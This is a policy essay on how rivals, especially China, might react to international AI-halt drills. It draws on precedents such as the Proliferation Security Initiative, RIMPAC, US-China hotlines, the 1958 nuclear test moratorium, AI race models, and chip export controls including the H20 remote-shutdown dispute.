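China is the rival whose reaction to an AI halt drill would matter most, and it has a long record with American-led exercises. It has stayed out of drills for stopping weapons shipments since those drills began in 2003. It sent ships to RIMPAC (Rim of the Pacific), a large naval exercise off Hawaii, in 2014 and 2016, but the United States withdrew China's invitation in 2018.

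### Stopping ships without China

In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), whose member states help each other intercept shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. Members rehearse searching ships that may well belong to non-members, so the PSI is the closest precedent for a coalition that practises enforcing an AI halt against states outside it.

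The initiative's first naval exercise took place in the Coral Sea, off north-eastern Australia, on 12 and 13 September 2003. Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Starts to Take Shape* describes how an American destroyer, Australian and Japanese ships, and French and Australian aircraft tracked down a merchant ship posing as a smuggler. They boarded it and seized its cargo while the other seven members watched. The members wanted to practise working together and to be seen doing so. Senior American officials argued that smugglers would have to work harder to hide their trade, which would make it less profitable.

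The exercise officially had no target, but senior Bush administration officials left little doubt that they had North Korea in mind. North Korea's state press called the exercises "blatant military provocations".

China objected more quietly. Shortly before the exercise, the Washington Post interviewed Liu Jieyi, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reprinted the interview. Liu said that China also opposed proliferation, but feared that boarding a ship could start a fight and that the intelligence behind a search might be wrong. Liu compared the plan to shooting a mosquito with a cannon. Zhang Yan, who later held the same post, objected on legal grounds. *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (Lanfranco, 2005) reports Zhang's complaint that the initiative had failed to "completely exclude the possibility of interdiction operations" outside international law.

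The worry about intelligence had a precedent in 1993, when the United States alleged that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found no such ingredients.

The legal worry looks weaker given the written principles of the Proliferation Security Initiative, which commit members to act only as far as national and international law allow. Boese explains that in international waters members can normally stop a foreign ship only if it is unmarked or its home country consents. But Zhang argued that nothing ruled out going further, and navies that have practised boarding ships are better able to go further if their governments change their minds about the law.

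China may also have had unstated reasons. The Diplomat's *Stepping Up Over N. Korea and WMD* (2010) suggests that China wanted to avoid annoying North Korea and that Chinese companies were themselves often accused of exporting sensitive technology. China did accept some forms of inspection. In July 2003 it joined an American customs programme that screens containers bound for the United States, and agreed to screening in Shanghai and Shenzhen. China had negotiated that arrangement, and its own officials ran the ports.

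The PSI grew without China. Davenport (2023), in *PSI Celebrates 20 Years*, reports that more than 100 states had endorsed its principles, and experts from 29 countries attended an exercise in Sydney (Australian Department of Defence, *Joint Statement Exercise Pacific Protector 2024*, 2024). China attended an outreach meeting in May 2008, but a U.S. Embassy Beijing cable, *China's Reaction* (2008), reports that a Chinese official told American diplomats afterwards that China's position had not changed. Some Chinese legal scholars were friendlier to the initiative. Yu (2010), in *China's Position on the Proliferation Security Initiative and Its Reappraisal*, argued that China should join, and Su (2012), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) and Interdiction at Sea*, took a fairly mild view of its legality after nearly a decade of practice.

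Neither persuaded the Chinese government. In *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs doesn't name the PSI, but it insists that new non-proliferation arrangements should rest on universal participation and democratic decision-making. Beijing takes much the same position on AI governance. A halt coalition that wrote its rules first and invited China later would face this objection.

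China's absence from the Proliferation Security Initiative's exercises was partly its own choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* notes that India has observed exercises without joining the initiative. A halt coalition could also let China observe without joining, though Beijing might refuse for fear of seeming to endorse the rules.

### North Korea's threat when the South joined

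South Korea had been only an observer of the PSI, partly because its government feared how the North would react. It considered joining after a North Korean rocket launch in April 2009 but put off the announcement. On 25 May North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, and the South joined the next day.

North Korea had already said it would treat this as an act of war. On 27 May it declared that its army was no longer bound by the Korean War armistice and threatened a "merciless retaliatory blow" if the South inspected its ships (Crail, 2009, *N. Korean Nuclear Test Prompts Global Rebuke*). It also said it could no longer guarantee the safety of American and South Korean ships (DW, 2009).

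This sounds much worse than it turned out to be. North Korea had disowned the armistice before and did so again in 2013. The two navies exchanged fire in November 2009, and the *Cheonan* sank the following March. But both incidents happened near a disputed sea border where the two sides had fought in 1999 and 2002, so the PSI is an unlikely explanation. The nuclear test came before the South's decision, so it can't have been a response to it.

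The threat may have been most useful to North Korea before the South joined, since it helped delay the South's decision for a few weeks. A state that dislikes an AI halt coalition could make similar threats to keep others from joining, whether or not it means to carry them out. The organisers would then have to judge the threats before seeing any reaction to an actual drill.

China and North Korea both objected to the same exercises, but China made legal arguments and kept cooperating in other ways. A halt coalition might reasonably expect the milder response from China if it practised only inspections the law already allowed, but not if it practised the cyber sabotage or strikes on data centres that the MIRI draft treaty would permit, because the PSI never claimed such powers.

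### China at RIMPAC

RIMPAC began in 1971 and now takes place every two years. China first took part in 2014, sending a destroyer, a frigate, a supply ship, a hospital ship and 1,100 personnel, according to the South China Morning Post's *China defends dispatch of spy ship to monitor US-led naval drills*. It also sent an uninvited surveillance ship, built to collect radio and radar signals, which stayed in international waters off Hawaii while the other four exercised with their hosts. A US Navy spokesman knew of no earlier case of a participant doing this.

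The Navy was fairly relaxed about the spy ship. *China Sends Spy Ship to RIMPAC Exercise* (The Maritime Executive, 2014) reported that the Navy had taken precautions to protect sensitive information and that China had sent a similar ship in 2012. China's defence ministry said the ship was acting in line with international law, according to *China Says Spy Ship Operations at RIMPAC 'In Line With International Law'* (Pacific Sentinel, 2014).

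The ministry's answer was correct by American standards. The United States holds that any navy may collect intelligence outside another country's territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast. But the answer was awkward for China, which has long objected when American ships and aircraft collect intelligence off its coast. Erickson and de La Bruyere (2014) argued in *Crashing Its Own Party* that the voyage would make it hard for Beijing to keep complaining.

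China had an understandable reason to want its own sensors at the exercise. A US law passed in 1999 bars the Pentagon from military contacts that would expose the Chinese armed forces to advanced American operations, so the crews of the four invited ships saw only part of the exercise. If a state invited to an AI halt drill were shown one idle data centre but refused entry to the next, it would have a similar reason to watch the second by satellite.

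At RIMPAC, China's navy practised with more than 20 others and gained some status by taking part, while the Americans saw Chinese crews at work. The Fiji Times reported that both countries had viewed the exercise as a way to ease tensions and reduce the risk of a miscalculation if their forces met in less friendly circumstances.

On 23 May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to that summer's exercise. In a statement reproduced by Erickson (2018), it said there was strong evidence that China had put anti-ship missiles, anti-aircraft missiles and jammers on disputed features in the South China Sea, and called the withdrawal an "initial response". The Chinese defence ministry replied that closing the door to communication did not help mutual trust, according to DW's *China slams US after disinvited from military drills*. Associated Press (2018) reported that the foreign minister, Wang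 Yi, compared China's island defences to American forces in Hawaii and Guam.

RIMPAC went ahead on about the same scale as in 2016 (World Economic Forum, *What the world's biggest naval exercise reveals about shifting balances of power*, 2018). A Chinese surveillance ship turned up again, and this time the exercise's maritime commander called it "very disappointing" that a non-participant might disrupt the drill (Erickson, 2018).

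China sent a surveillance ship in 2012, when it was not taking part, in 2014, when it was, and in 2018, after it was disinvited. In 2016 the surveillance ship off Hawaii was Russian. If China sent none that year, a second invitation may have made it less eager to watch from outside, but the evidence for this is weak. The hosts' tone was clearly calmer when China's navy was also their guest.

Neither China's attendance nor its exclusion seems to have affected the dispute. China did most of the dredging for its artificial islands in 2014 and 2015, while it was a RIMPAC participant. In 2022, four years after its exclusion, the American commander in the region said that China had fully militarised at least three of them. Withdrawing the invitation was a quick and easy way for the United States to show displeasure, but it became difficult to reverse in August 2018, when Congress barred China from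 RIMPAC until the defence secretary could certify, among other things, that it had removed its weapons from the islands.

### Why openness can feel like exposure

American officials tend to see military openness as good for everyone, because rivals who know more should be less likely to blunder into a war. Chinese writers have often replied that it mainly helps the stronger side. Lu Yin, a researcher at China's National Defense University, argued in 2009 that "obviously, transparency is in favor of the strong, as deterrence". Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, quotes this and similar remarks by other Chinese officers. A research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, wrote in Beijing Review (2012) that weaker countries become "even more vulnerable if their limited military resources are exposed".

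A made-up example shows why this argument is serious. A rival thinks a state has between 50 and 200 missiles. If the state has 50 and publishes the number, the rival no longer has to worry about the other 150. If it also reveals where they are, the rival knows where to aim. A state with 2,000 missiles can publish the same information and still frighten its rivals, because none could hope to destroy them all.

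The *Beijing Review* article illustrates the point with the story of Zhuge Liang, a third-century statesman who defeated a much stronger enemy by making an empty fortress look like a trap. But secrecy can leave the weaker state facing a larger arsenal than if it had told the truth, because a rival unsure whether that state has 50 missiles or 200 may prepare for 200.

China has instead offered openness about its intentions, not its capabilities. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the article argues that the number of its warheads therefore matters little. That is a sensible position for China. An American planner would sensibly answer that the number matters a great deal, because a government can break a promise quickly but needs years to build warheads.

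Kardon found that the Chinese argument was already shifting in 2010 as China grew stronger. China publicised a missile-defence test that January, and a *Global Times* editorial in July was headlined "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence". Much of the new openness displayed military strength more than it disclosed information. Major General Luo Yuan, of the Academy of Military Sciences, said that China practised transparency through exercises and parades, whereas the United States "practices transparency through wars".

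A stronger China won't necessarily become more open about everything. Hudson Institute's *Hagel's Visit Highlights Greater Chinese Military Transparency* suggests that Chinese leaders came to keep secrets for a different reason, which was to avoid drawing attention to a rapid build-up and provoking others to respond.

The same inspection in a halt drill could be a much larger concession for one side than for the other. If two states each opened every large cluster for a day, the one with less compute would reveal how far behind it was and where its few important sites were, while the other would mostly display its strength. Inspecting a single cluster on each side, chosen by the host, would reduce this problem but prove much less. A government that treats its chips as China has treated its missiles would probably find it easier to explain the purpose of a drill than to disclose how many chips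 it involved.

### Hotlines that one side may not answer

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998, less than two years after a crisis over Taiwan. Under the agreement, officers from both sides meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air, but it did not set rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. American officers mostly wanted to discuss how to conduct such encounters safely, while Chinese officers wanted to discuss why American forces were surveying and spying near China's coast at all. From Beijing's point of view, detailed safety rules could make that surveillance easier and suggest that China accepted it.

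On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days after their emergency landing. American officials complained that for hours nobody in Beijing would take their calls.

The two governments later added more channels. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* lists a defence telephone link from 2008 and memoranda from 2014 on encounters at sea and in the air and on notification of major military activities. The notification memorandum is voluntary, so each government decides what to disclose. This suits China's view of transparency better than the Vienna Document's fixed troop thresholds, but it also means that either government can withhold notice without breaking a rule.

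Even with the new telephone, China could refuse to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister. China declined, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a call.

The Chinese side has tended to argue that trust must come before a hotline. To Americans this defeats the purpose of having one, since it is most useful when relations are terrible. Chinese officials have reportedly also compared crisis channels to giving a speeding driver a seat belt, because the United States may send more aircraft close to China if it knows that a phone call can contain an accident. That worry is reasonable, but it does little to protect the people involved if an accident happens.

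China does sometimes answer American calls. The Quincy Institute writes that in October 2020 Chinese leaders feared an American attack before the presidential election, reportedly in part because of American exercises in the South China Sea. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, reached his Chinese counterpart by phone and told him that no attack was coming. China may answer more readily when it wants reassurance than when it wants to show anger, though one call can't establish a pattern.

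Both the United States and China have suspended military contacts. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, records that the United States broke them off in 1989 after the killings around Tiananmen Square and resumed them in 1993. China cancelled meetings under the maritime agreement in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

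Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, nevertheless propose the maritime agreement as a model for talks about AI incidents. They argue that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. The agreement has survived several disputes. It is quite a good model for routine meetings but a worrying one for a halt, which may require an answer within hours during the sort of dispute that has interrupted the meetings.

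The Quincy Institute also criticises the existing agreements for dealing mainly with accidents between forces on routine duty and hardly involving the senior leaders who would make decisions in a crisis. A ping test that requires a decision would therefore have to reach those leaders. The organisers should repeat it when relations are bad, since a line that works in a quiet month may be useless after an arms sale to Taiwan.

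### Separating attendance from Taiwan and the South China Sea

China was absent from the PSI and present at RIMPAC, but attendance may not explain the difference in its reactions, because the exercises have different purposes. PSI members practise searching other people's ships, while RIMPAC covers many tasks that threaten nobody in particular. China might have disliked the PSI just as much if it had taken part. Its ties to North Korea gave it a further reason to stay away, and Taiwan may have given it another, since the Congressional Research Service reports that Taiwan has taken part in interdictions.

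RIMPAC before and after 2018 is a better comparison, because the exercise stayed roughly the same while China's participation changed. But the United States withdrew the invitation because of the South China Sea dispute, so any later hostility could have come from that dispute rather than the exclusion. The hotlines present the same difficulty, since China cancelled the maritime meetings because of existing tension over Taiwan.

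The record is evidence against claims that China's attendance makes a large difference. Two invitations to RIMPAC did not restrain China in the South China Sea, and in at least one of those years it still stationed its own surveillance ship outside the exercise. China has also been outside the PSI for two decades and has not responded to it with any obvious military action. The content and target of an exercise probably matter more than who attends.

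Inviting a rival to an exercise gives it information and gives the two militaries some practice in dealing with each other, but the host can also withdraw the invitation. If Washington invited Chinese officials to an AI halt drill and then disinvited them over Taiwan, Beijing could reasonably fear that a real halt would be just as easy to turn against it. The organisers would do better to agree beforehand on the few reasons for which either side may withdraw an invitation, and to exclude territorial disputes.

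## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958: whether an expected stop makes states hurry

If a halt drill led states to race ahead before a real halt, it would speed up the training that its organisers wanted to be able to stop. The best historical test of this worry is the pause in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in late 1958. The Americans and the Soviets each tested more bombs that year than in any earlier year.

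### How three governments came to stop

The Soviet Union had been calling for a test ban since the mid-1950s. At the end of March 1958 it announced that it was halting its tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, first agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to sponsor a conference of scientists on detecting secret tests. On 22 August, as the conference ended, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too. Britain made the same offer, so all three countries had 70 days' notice.

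The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in early November and then stopped too. The three governments had not signed a treaty, and no inspectors checked on them. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Moscow feared inspectors might discover how much it had exaggerated the number of nuclear weapons it could deliver.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
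| January–March 1958 | 2 | about 13 | 0 |
| April–June 1958 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| July–September 1958 | 24 | 2 | 4 |
| October–December 1958 | 29 | about 19 | 0 |
| January 1959–August 1961 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| September–December 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 |

### Whether the deadline caused the rush

The United States appears to have rushed its tests. All 29 of its tests in the last quarter of 1958 took place in October. It fired 13 bombs in Nevada between 16 and 30 October, five of them in the last two days, not counting safety experiments, which check that a damaged weapon won't explode by accident. It had usually alternated between the Pacific and Nevada from year to year, but in 1958 it tested in both.

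Much of this was planned before Eisenhower set a date. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, McCone reminded the president that the commission had sent him the year's plans on 29 January. They included a large Pacific series, which began in April, and a short series of small underground explosions in Nevada in October and November. In June, Eisenhower approved the Nevada series and some extra Pacific tests.

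The deadline seems to have changed the Nevada series. It started in September instead of October and grew to 37 tests. Of the 13 bombs in the last two weeks, ten exploded on towers or under balloons, although the January plan had been for underground explosions. Towers and balloons take less time to prepare than tunnels, which may be why the commission used so many.

Of the 77 American tests in 1958, 40 came after the August announcement, and some of those would have happened without it. The announcement can therefore explain at most about half of the year's tests. American planners may have expected a ban as early as January, given years of Soviet proposals, so fear of a ban could also have prompted some of the earlier tests. But the number of tests was already rising, from 18 in 1956 to 32 in 1957. The record doesn't show how much of the 1958 increase came from fear of a ban and how much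 from ordinary growth in the weapons programme.

Soviet leaders gained an advantage in the spring by choosing when to halt their own tests. They stopped just after finishing a series, when the United States was about to start one. They resumed on 30 September, complaining that the Western powers had gone on testing, and set off about 21 bombs in five weeks. They could have been retaliating or rushing to test before the expected stop.

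Britain had been hurrying for longer, because its government feared that a ban would come before it had a working hydrogen bomb. Britain became more willing to stop testing after the US Congress changed the law in July 1958 to let it receive American weapon designs, which could provide much of what it had wanted from testing. A state that fears a halt would keep it in second place in AI might also hurry less if it were promised access to some of the leader's models.

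### Preparing to start again

The pause lasted almost three years but was incomplete. France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested four bombs in the Sahara between February 1960 and April 1961. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, carried out about 35 experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, and the United States did not count them as tests.

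At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, pledged not to resume testing in the air and to exhaust diplomacy before testing underground, according to the JFK Library. In July 1961 Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that they would test again that autumn. He announced the decision at the end of August, and the first bomb exploded on 1 September.

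The Soviet Union then carried out 59 tests in four months, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest human-made explosion ever. It could hardly have designed and built all those devices in seven weeks, so its laboratories must have done much of the work during the pause. The United States was ready for small underground tests and held one in Nevada on 15 September. It did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962, partly because Kennedy was reluctant and partly because American preparations were less advanced.

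In March 1962 Kennedy said the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. When the Senate considered a treaty to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in 1963, the military chiefs asked for safeguards in return for their support. These included an active programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories and the ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly. The United States kept a test base ready on Johnston Island in the Pacific for years afterwards. After its last nuclear test, in 1992, it settled on staying ready to resume underground testing at two to three years' notice.

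The Soviet resumption of nuclear testing led the United States to adopt a lasting policy of being ready to leave the next agreement. An AI halt drill would build some of the same readiness, because it ends with companies restarting their training runs. A rival might worry more about how quickly the organiser can restart than about how well it stops. The organiser could reassure rivals a little by publishing the restart schedule and bringing clusters back online in stages.

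### When expecting a halt pays

A small model shows when a state would hurry. The numbers are invented. Let p be the chance of a halt, G the gain from being further ahead when positions freeze, and c the cost of hurrying, such as extra chips and neglected safety work. The state hurries if:

p × G > c

Suppose that G is 100 and c is 10. If the state sees a 5% chance of a halt, it expects to gain 5 by hurrying, which is less than c, so it doesn't hurry. If a drill raises its estimate to 20%, the expected gain rises to 20 and the state hurries. The break-even point is 10%, so a drill that raised the estimate from 5% to 8% wouldn't change what the state does. Neither would one that raised it from 20% to 30%, because the state would already be hurrying.

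Hurrying also helps only if the work is finished before the halt. If half of all possible halts would come in the middle of a training run, the expected gain at 20% falls from 20 to 10, and the state would only break even. A halt with little warning is therefore less likely to cause a rush than one with a date set in advance. Eisenhower gave 70 days' notice, which was enough for laboratories that already had bombs ready to test.

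One state's hurrying can make another hurry. If the United States sped up, China would be further behind when a halt froze positions, so China's G might rise from 100 to 250. China would then hurry even if it still thought the chance of a halt was only 5%, since 0.05 × 250 is 12.5. A drill that alarmed one government could therefore lead others to hurry, even if they had barely noticed the drill.

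Governments can address this worry with a halt designed to shrink G. They could allow each state only the models it had on some past date, or set a common limit on capability. If such a rule cut G from 100 to 20, a state that saw a 20% chance of a halt would expect to gain only 4 by hurrying. The organisers of a drill could also announce that any later halt would use a baseline date before the drill, so that no state would gain by reacting to the drill.

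This is a good answer in principle, but the baseline date must already have passed when governments announce it. If states can guess the date in advance, they have a new deadline to beat. Each state would also have to prove what it had on that date, and inspectors would need old records. A rule could ban the use of a newer model, but the researchers who built it would still know how to build one. Similarly, a cap on new training runs would do little to remove a state's gain from a larger model it had already finished, unless the cap also restricted the use of that model.

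A drill may also leave p, rivals' estimate of the chance of a halt, unchanged. Rivals would probably learn very little about that chance from a tenth annual rehearsal, but they could learn a lot from a first rehearsal held a few weeks after a serious AI accident. Nobody has measured how much a drill changes this estimate, and the 1958 moratorium can't show it because Eisenhower was announcing a real stop.

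### What formal models of a race add

Game theorists have studied the risks of hurrying more closely, usually by assuming that a team gains speed by giving up safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

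The results depend on two quantities, μ and enmity (e). When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

The model's surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. Working through its formulas for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

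| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When both capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, capped at 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay in front. With a lead of 1, it chooses complete safety. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and the winner is weak only if both teams are. Secrecy is therefore safer in the first two rows, but openness is safer in the third, where skill counts for little.

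In 2013 it was reasonable to assume that nobody knew even their own capability, because nobody knew what building such an AI would take. Companies now test their models constantly, so the other two columns fit the present better. A halt drill with foreign inspectors could move governments from the middle column towards the last one if the inspectors learned how much compute their hosts had.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. The chance that state i beats state j is:

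e^(m × k_i) / (e^(m × k_i) + e^(m × k_j))

Here k is a state's capability minus its safety, m is the "decisiveness" of the race, and e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. At m = 1, a lead of 0.1 in k gives a state a 52% chance of winning. At m = 6, the same lead gives it a 65% chance, and a lead of 0.5 gives it 95%. A state therefore gains more by trading a little safety for speed when the race is more decisive.

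Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states are open about their capabilities, those that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover they are close cut corners to win. In the example they plot, with high enmity, openness is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. They also find that races become more dangerous if the loser's work can cause a disaster too. That seems realistic for AI, since a company can lose control of a model even if a rival has a better one.

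Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases. In the 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real number secret. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had about 40 and the Soviet Union had four. In 1957 the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed everyone that the Soviet Union was ahead, and the Americans, who were close behind, sped up their own programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most states have accepted the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, knowing how far behind the nuclear powers they are. The cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one for each combination of secrecy and the size of the gap between rivals.

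Neither model includes a halt, and their findings about information concern capability, not whether a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms, finds that when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will give up first.

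On this reasoning, the best drill would let rivals confirm that training had stopped but reveal as little as possible about how good the models were. Inspectors could read sealed meters on a cluster without seeing the code or the test scores. Hiding the size of the cluster would be harder, because inspectors would need to know that the meters covered all of it.

Researchers disagree about whether states would want to stop at all. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the American research institute RAND, comes close to the opposite view. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would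 gain from cooperating. Cooperation between the United States and China gives the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the chance of a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable.

A state alarmed by an enforcement drill might therefore move its chips, hide them or strike first, as well as train faster. The simple inequality above omits the first three responses.

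Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models' assumed payoffs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which examines when self-interest would lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and none from a complete pause. It also varies how much the winner gains, from no advantage to winner-takes-all. A government that thought the risk was 1%, or that the winner would take everything, would have much less reason to pause. In another RAND report, states decide whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks, which include losing control of the AI and a conflict between great powers. A joint drill might show each government how seriously the other takes those risks, particularly if both accepted the losses from an inspected stop.

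### Buying chips before the export controls

Chinese companies have more recently faced a deadline like the one in 1958. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, then pressed its allies to follow. In March 2023 the Dutch government said it would restrict exports of some machines made by ASML, the main supplier of the equipment that prints circuits onto chips. The rules took effect in September, and ASML could keep shipping under existing licences until the end of the year.

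ASML made 8% of its machine sales in China in the first quarter of 2023, 24% in the second and 46% in the third. In December, the last month before the licences ran out, China imported about $1.1 billion of this equipment from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier. Its imports of chipmaking machines from all countries rose 14% over the year, to almost $40 billion, while its total imports fell.

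The timing closely fits a rush to beat the deadline, but the deadline wasn't the only cause. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. Many of the machines were also older models that the new rules did not cover. China's share of sales did not fall when the deadline passed, and was 49% in the first quarter of 2024. Buyers may have been preparing for further controls, or China may have been building a lot of factories.

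Some buyers of AI chips ordered too late to avoid export restrictions. In the summer of 2023, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia processors, including A800s, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. About $4 billion of the order was due for delivery in 2024, but the United States restricted the A800 in October 2023. In 2024, Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, before Washington restricted it that December. China provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from that memory in the first half of 2024.

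These buyers were preparing for controls on China alone. They had more to fear than a state facing a halt that applied to everyone, and stockpiling was an obvious defence. If a halt drill included practice in blocking chip exports, Chinese companies would have good reason to order chips before the next drill.

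## Chip controls and remote shutdown: what a halt drill would reveal

Chinese companies stockpiled chips because they knew that Washington could cut them off. A live halt drill could show them, and everyone else, how well that power works. Several times since 2025, governments have used similar powers or seemed to be preparing them, and the responses suggest how rivals might react to a drill.

### What an observer would learn

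During a live drill, other governments would see who gives the order, what law it rests on and how long companies take to obey. Until companies try to stop all training, nobody can tell whether they need an hour or a week, even if a minister believes they could do it within a day.

A realistic drill would also involve the firms on which a halt depends. The tools proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* each work at a chokepoint, such as chip production, distribution or users' access to the hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) lists Nvidia and Huawei among the firms that design AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among those that can make them. Rivals don't know whether a Taiwanese factory would hold back deliveries if an American official asked, or wait for an order from its own government.

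The organisers would want to know what the halt failed to reach, such as clusters abroad, military sites or older chips missing from the records. Finding these gaps is one of the best reasons to hold a drill, but if the organisers published a list of them, rivals would learn where others could keep training during a real halt. The organisers could instead publish how much training stopped and keep the gaps private until they had closed them, though rivals might then suspect that some gaps were deliberate.

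Friendly governments would also be watching the drill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but companies are also building abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that these investments could become dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. If a cluster in an allied country went idle on Washington's order, the host government would learn how little control it had over a data center on its own territory.

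### Watching and cutting off

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". They argued that networks of finance, trade and data tend to concentrate in a few hubs, usually for commercial reasons. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions. A government could track AI chips if each chip reported its location, and could cut owners off if each chip needed a licence to run.

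States don't always want rivals to know about such a power. *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by Brendan Green and Austin Long, examines secret military capabilities. A state may gain influence by revealing one, since a rival can't be deterred by something it has never heard of, but the rival can then look for a countermeasure. Revealing therefore makes more sense when a countermeasure would be difficult or when the state has other capabilities to fall back on.

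The main countermeasure to chip controls is a domestic chip industry, which takes years to build. A government could therefore show that it can shut off chips and still keep most of its advantage for some time. A rival that reasoned this way might see a halt drill as a deliberate display of power, even if the organisers only wanted to test their procedures.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with American export rules. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over concerns that H20s could be tracked and turned off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. According to Xinhua (2025), the Chinese state news agency, the regulator was concerned because some American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and American AI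 experts had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator asked Nvidia for explanations and proof, but did not publish evidence that the H20 had either function.

The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which eight members of the U.S. House introduced on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill was 11 weeks old and had not passed when China reacted to it. If Beijing would summon a company over a proposal, it would probably take a rehearsal at least as seriously.

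In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such function and argued that they shouldn't. It said a built-in switch would give hackers a single point to attack, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Its main precedent was the Clipper Chip of 1993, the US National Security Agency's attempt to combine strong encryption with government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

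Nvidia's security argument holds even though the company wanted to keep its Chinese customers. It applies most clearly to switches that owners don't know about or haven't agreed to. Two governments that agreed on a halt could install controls openly and let each other's engineers examine them. The controls would still give hackers a target, so the governments would need to judge whether the halt was worth that risk.

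A denial that the chips can be shut down remotely is also hard to prove. Even if Chinese companies' American chips kept working throughout a halt drill, they could still have a switch that nobody had used.

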